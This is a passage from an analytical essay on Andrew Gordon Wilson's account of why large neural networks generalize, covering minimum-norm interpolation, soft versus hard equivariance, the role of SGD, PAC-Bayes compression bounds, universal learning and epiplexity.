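w* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The position paper has (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy instead, but XᵀX has no inverse when d exceeds n.

In Wilson's example, each feature is the target plus independent noise of variance 1. If the weights add up to s, the expected squared error on a new point is

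(1 − s)² E[y²] + ‖w‖²

When d is close to n, an exact fit needs very large weights, so ‖w‖² and the test error rise sharply. With many more features, each weight can be about 1/d, which makes ‖w‖² about 1/d too. Extra features can never raise the smallest norm of an exact fit, because setting the new weights to zero recovers the old solution.

With α fixed and the features unscaled, effective dimensionality cannot fall as d grows, because each new feature adds a term to XXᵀ that cannot lower any eigenvalue. Wilson says that it also falls in this example, so the decline he plots presumably depends on some rescaling. The norm explains the example more directly.

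### Soft preferences instead of hard constraints

Wilson applies the same reasoning to network design. A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, f(Tx) = T f(x). Convolutional layers build in this property for image shifts. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *It's time to say goodbye to hard (equivariance) constraints*, Wilson calls soft preferences "almost always preferable", even to exact constraints.

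His main evidence is residual pathway priors, which he and two colleagues introduced in 2021. Such a prior has one part for weights that respect a symmetry and another for weights that break it, and the modeller can favour the first. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as building the symmetry in. When the symmetry was only approximate, or absent, the soft preference did much better than the built-in constraint. The strength of the preference usually mattered little. These results make a soft preference a safe default, but they show little advantage when the symmetry is exact. Wilson also points out that vision transformers, which have no built-in shift symmetry, can come closer to it after training than convolutional networks, which break it slightly through sampling and edge effects.

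There are good arguments for hard constraints. In the interview, Tim Scarfe drew on geometric deep learning, a field that builds symmetries into networks, to argue that enforcing a symmetry excludes no correct answer if the process behind the data has that symmetry. Keith Duggar gave the example of a robot whose model does not quite conserve energy. A gain of 0.1% per step would multiply the energy by about 2.7 after 1,000 steps and by about 22,000 after 10,000, so a model that learns a symmetry almost perfectly may not be good enough. Also, if a small model class is wrong for the problem, its training error will probably be high, which gives an early warning that a model able to fit anything would not.

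Wilson was milder in the interview than in the abstract. He said that encoding a known constraint was not particularly controversial, and he called convolutions "a great idea" for a fixed data set. He mainly argued that exact constraints are rare in practice. A real pendulum, for example, loses energy to the air.

He also disputes the conclusion, which many readers draw from "The Bitter Lesson", that inductive biases don't matter. In that 2019 essay, Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Wilson (2025) replied in a post that "better inductive biases mean better scaling exponents". For example, if error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is computation, halving the error takes about a million times the computation when a = 0.05, but about 100,000 times when a = 0.06. His group has changed such exponents with new layer designs, though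 he calls this a proof of concept. With unlimited data, the best designs did not share parameters as convolutions do.

### Whether the optimizer does the work

Wilson thinks that SGD helps networks generalize, but that its role is overstated. Its random batches are commonly thought to steer training away from bad solutions. He cites Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who in 2021 trained large networks on the full data set at every step, without random batches, and got nearly the same accuracy. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried "guess and check", drawing weights at random until the training loss was low enough. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This is the cleaner evidence because it involves no optimizer, but the method only works on problems small enough for a random guess to succeed.

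Wilson argues that an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find bad solutions in a large network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues found such solutions with plain SGD. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights of different sizes. With a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size for each weight, cut the spread in test accuracy from 26.5 points to 4.3. A well-tuned SGD recipe with larger steps, a weight penalty and data augmentation eliminated the spread and reached 94.2%.

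Das and colleagues varied the starting weights but did not compare random batches with full-batch training, so their results do not contradict Geiping's. They also do not refute guess and check, which likewise depends on the range it draws weights from. The results do show that a large network can fit its training data and still generalize badly, even without an adversary. Random batches are probably not essential, but the training recipe as a whole matters more than Wilson's argument suggests.

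### Why scale should favour simple solutions

Wilson told his interviewers that it is "largely an open question" why large networks tend toward simple solutions. His best intuition is that flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, are more compressible because they need less precision to store, and that they occupy far more volume than sharp ones. The volume of a region in d dimensions grows with the dth power of its radius, so a flat region 10% wider than a sharp one has about 14,000 times the volume in 100 dimensions and more than 10⁴¹ times in 1,000. A random search would then almost always land in the flat region.

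He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because adding parameters doesn't always change the geometry in this way. The argument also assumes that the flat region stays wider in each new direction, which is much of what needs explaining.

Flatness also depends on the model's parametrization. In f(x) = w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the total curvature is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Wilson accepts this problem but points out that SGD and ordinary weight penalties also depend on the parametrization. The smallest-norm argument shows why extra features help in the linear case, but an equivalent step is still missing for deep networks.

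### What linear models leave out

A polynomial that overfits benignly refutes the claim that only neural networks do. The example explains less about why networks generalize, because Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, while nobody designed the corresponding preference in a network. Lavie and colleagues write that the linear results apply almost unchanged to "lazy" networks, which are so wide that their weights barely move during training. These networks behave like linear models with fixed features. Practical networks are often far from this regime and change their features as they learn.

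Wilson names representation learning first among the things he grants are relatively distinctive about deep learning. A linear model, wᵀφ(x), uses features φ that are fixed in advance, while a neural network, wᵀφ(x, v), also learns the parameters v of its features, and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them alike. This can let it predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on distant angles. Some other methods also learn their features, but Wilson considers neural networks unusually efficient at it in high dimensions.

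He also lists mode connectivity, the name for the low-loss paths he and his colleagues found in 2018. These paths are closer to straight lines in larger networks. His group later found whole volumes of good solutions, and he suspects that some solutions only look sharp because they lie near the edge of such a volume. Linear regression has no counterpart, because its best solutions already form one connected set. Finding the paths led to stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights late in training to find a flatter solution.

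The last item is relative universality. Researchers used to choose different architectures for images, sequences and tables, but now use transformers for almost everything. Wilson calls this a significant movement towards universality, but says deep learning is nowhere near completely universal.

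## Compression, universal learning and the value of data

Near the end of the 2020 tutorial, Wilson discussed PAC-Bayes bounds, guarantees on a model's error on new data. He called the framework "very promising" but wrote on the slide that it "tends not to be prescriptive about model construction" and does little to show why a model generalizes. The bounds improved with a compact prior and few parameters, but he wanted a prior with wide support and many parameters. Averaging over several basins also greatly improved predictions without improving the bounds.

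By 2025 Wilson had changed his mind. In the position paper, he writes that such bounds give "a rigorous conceptual understanding" of how large networks generalize, and he draws from them a "prescription for building general-purpose learners". In the intervening years, he and his colleagues had developed bounds that can get tighter as models grow.

### How the bound works

The simplest of these guarantees is the countable hypothesis bound. For a model h trained on n independent examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

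R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

- R(h) is the model's expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is its error on the training data.
- Δ is the range of the error, which is 1 if every answer is simply right or wrong.
- P(h) is the probability of the model under a prior that someone fixed before seeing the data.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

For a single model chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that its training error is misleadingly low. But training picks a model because it fits the data, so the bound has to hold for every model at once. The proof gives each model its own margin, wide enough to limit that model's chance of failure to P(h)δ, where P(h) is its prior probability. The prior probabilities add up to at most one, so the total chance of failure is at most δ. Improbable models need wide margins, but the number of models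 in the class doesn't appear in the formula. The prior doesn't have to be true or to be the one that guided training, and a badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser.

Wilson uses the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives a model h a probability P(h) of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute K, but the size of any file that stores the model gives an upper limit. If the compressed file has C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. Evaluating the generalization bound therefore requires training a model, measuring its training error, and compressing it to find the file size.

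As an illustration, take 50,000 training examples, 95% confidence and an error between 0 and 1. The formula then gives these penalties:

| Compressed size of the model | Percentage points added to training error |
|---|---|
| 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) | 24 |
| 24,000 bits | 41 |
| 144,000 bits | 100 |
| 166,000 bits | 107 |

The bound is vacuous above roughly 144,000 bits, because an error can't exceed 100%. Storing ten million weights at 32 bits each would add about 4,700 percentage points to the bound, so a model that size must be heavily compressed for the bound to be informative.

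The last row covers random labels. A random choice among ten classes takes about 3.32 bits to record, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits, and hardly any set of random labels has a much shorter description. A network that has memorized them must contain that information, so the bound gives no guarantee even when the training error is zero. That is correct, since the network's true error is about 90%. If the same network compresses well after training on real labels, the bound distinguishes the two cases, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had demanded of any measure of generalization.

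### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020 Wilson gave, as an example of a successful bound, one that guaranteed at least 80% accuracy on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and four colleagues published *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks inside a low-dimensional subspace, so that a small set of numbers determined all the weights, and then rounded those numbers coarsely. For a model with millions of parameters, they guaranteed with 95% probability an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that compression "alone" explains many of the ways networks generalize.

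Extending generalization bounds to language models took further work because the words in a text depend on one another and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson's group dealt with both problems, and its bounds now cover models with billions of parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes best use of computation. The number of parameters per data point then stays constant, so parameter counting gives no reason to expect larger models to generalize better. But the variance of the loss and the error from storing the weights less precisely both fall with scale. The paper uses a new inequality that accounts for the variance, and the resulting bound on the gap between training and true loss shrinks predictably as models grow. The bound covers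 the pretraining task of predicting more text of the same kind, not new tasks.

### What a bound leaves unexplained

Wilson points out that anyone can evaluate a generalization bound for a trained model, whatever optimizer produced it. This is useful in a guarantee but limits the bound as an explanation. Its value is the same whether the model came from gradient descent, random guessing or a programmer. The bound explains why a model that compresses to a small file and fits 50,000 examples will probably fit the next one, but not why training should produce a model that compresses so well. Wilson leaves that question largely open.

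In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) write that most bounds for medium-to-large networks are either vacuous or apply only to a modified version of the network. They instead bound a simpler substitute model and measure, on unlabelled data, how often it disagrees with the original. Wilson answers the complaint about modified networks by saying that networks confined to a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models don't depend on this restriction.

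Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested the 2022 method. The compressed networks made many errors on their own training data, and as the training set grew, their training error rose towards their test error while the complexity term stayed almost flat. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because of the errors that compression introduces, and that it may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalizes. This is a serious objection to the claim in the 2022 title, because the puzzle was that networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and these compressed networks don't fit perfectly.

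Zhang and Louis's alternative fits Wilson's general outlook better. It is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training set. This probability is a marginal likelihood, which Wilson and his colleagues had criticized as a way to choose between trained models. On two-class versions of three image datasets, the bound correctly ranked the datasets by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as data increased. It comes closer to explaining what training finds, because it measures how common good solutions are before training starts. But they compute it with a Gaussian process, so it can't capture the effects of the optimizer or of learned features.

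In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe another test that supports the link between compression and generalization. They split the training data into 40 blocks and trained on progressively more of them. Before adding each block, they measured how many bits it took to encode the block's labels with the current network. They added up these bit counts and subtracted the number of bits it took to encode all the labels with the final network. The difference is called the prequential regret, and they prove that, under certain conditions, it is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

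Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. The best competing measure reached 0.72. Results on 99 CIFAR-100 networks were similar, apart from three that had barely learned their training data. The theory assumes that the networks fit their training data almost perfectly and that the test set is finite and fixed.

The correlation is less surprising than it looks, however. Each block is new to the network when it is scored, so the regret is close to a running total of the generalization gap on smaller training sets. One would expect that total to predict the final gap whether or not networks generalize because their weights have a short description.

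### Why one model might serve many problems

In the Vienna keynote of May 2024, Wilson used compression to argue that general intelligence is possible. He was responding to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that every learner does equally well on average over all possible data sets. For example, if a learner has seen some labelled photographs and must label a new one, each of ten labels is correct equally often across all possible labellings, so every method is right one time in ten. Many people have concluded from this that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner.

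Wilson answers that real data sets don't arise that way. Fewer than one in 2^c strings of a given length can be shortened by c bits, so a file that compresses by only 100 bits, about 13 bytes, would turn up less than once in 10³⁰ random draws. The theorems average almost entirely over noise, while photographs, text and tables of measurements all have structure. Wilson argues that if different problems share much of that structure, a single model biased toward simple solutions can do well on many of them.

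His evidence comes mainly from a paper with Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and Keefer Rowan. They derived meaningful error bounds on tabular data for convolutional networks, which were designed for images. They also found that GPT-3 generates simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that this bias is stronger in larger models. Even GPT models with random weights are more likely to generate simple sequences, so some of the bias must come from the architecture. In related work, Wilson and colleagues found that a language model trained only on text could forecast time series about as well as models built for the purpose.

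The tabular result shows that an image network can learn something from a table, but a bound doesn't show that the network would beat a method designed for tables. The forecasting result is better evidence of generality because it includes a comparison with methods designed for forecasting.

Goldblum and colleagues also think worries about overfitting to benchmark test sets are overblown. The countable hypothesis bound gives one reason to agree. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, true error exceeds test error by at most 1.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 points for the best of a thousand, provided that nobody used the test results to design the models.

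Wilson concluded in Vienna that universal learning in the real world "should be possible". He returned to the theme in his September 2025 AutoML keynote, "Prescriptions for Universal Learning". The prescription in that year's position paper is a flexible model combined with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

### Whether simplicity is universal

The theoretical ideal behind this prescription is Solomonoff induction, which predicts with every possible program at once and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) builds on an argument by Hilary Putnam to question whether this ideal offers much guidance. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor fails at every step, even though a short addition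 to its own code would generate the whole sequence. So no predictor that a computer can run is universal. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can run it, and every practical approximation loses the universality that made it attractive.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Wilson replies that translating between languages adds at most a constant, typically no more than kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This is a fair answer for language models, but not for the smaller problem in the table above, where two extra kilobytes would raise the penalty from 24 points to 41. The bound is valid for any language fixed in advance, but a poor choice of language can make it too loose to be useful.

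Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights tend to represent functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. He considers such a finding interesting but writes that it "can only be a starting point". Researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit this bias. The same applies to Goldblum's results on untrained language models. This objection is weaker against Wilson's practical claim, which requires only that the biases of real networks suit a wide range of real problems.

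### Epiplexity

Wilson's 2026 talks concern a related weakness, that Kolmogorov complexity assumes unlimited computation. The University of Wisconsin's SILO seminar cancelled his 25 February talk. Bradford announced a colloquium with the same abstract for 27 February, and the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar* also advertised the talk.

The paper behind them is by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, with Wilson as a coauthor. It starts from three apparent paradoxes, in which standard information theory seems to conflict with practice:

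- Deterministic processing cannot add meaningful information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned superhuman play from simple rules and a short algorithm, without any human games.
- The total information in data does not depend on the order in which one reads them. Yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.
- A model that fits data by maximum likelihood can at best match the process that generated them. Yet in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules, a learner that can't afford to simulate every cell can learn about moving objects that appear nowhere in the rules.

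Finzi and colleagues resolve these by limiting the learner's computation. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that this learner can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to the learner.

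An idealized generator that stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits shows the difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of its output is only about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. But a learner without the key, and without time to search for it, can't predict the output better than chance. For that learner, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

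No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler method takes the area under the training loss curve above its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial repetition, because the loss falls almost immediately. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same calculation to compare networks on the same data, where a large total is a bad sign. Finzi and colleagues use it to compare data sets, and a large total means that a data set had more to learn.

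The simpler method relies on a heuristic to separate structure from noise. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions during training. It usually gives lower figures but ranks data sets similarly. Both methods use the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description for a given amount of computation.

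In most data sets, epiplexity is orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. Finzi and colleagues report that it helps explain why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images. They also found that some orderings of the same data increase epiplexity and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss gets worse. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not it is useful for a particular task. They prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

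Epiplexity changes the argument for universal learning more than it changes the bounds. The bounds use the file size of a network that already runs on a real computer, so they don't depend on the true Kolmogorov complexity. But the 2024 keynote explained general-purpose models by the low Kolmogorov complexity of real data. The key generator's output also has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet no practical network could learn it. Low complexity is therefore not enough, and the data must contain patterns that a learner can find with the computation it has. Epiplexity also shifts attention from choosing a model, the subject of Wilson's talks since 2020, to choosing its training data.

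### The forecast about scientific theories

Wilson ended the Vienna keynote by saying that the discovery of scientific theories is more than 100 years away. He asked how anyone could develop an algorithm that would propose "a theory like general relativity". The slide gives no basis for the 100-year estimate. Compression offers a way to judge a theory once someone has written it down, but not a practical way to come up with one.

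Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, produced by its AI agents. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. These results make an estimate of a century seem long, but a proof settles a question within accepted axioms, while a new physical theory needs its own principles and must agree with measurements.
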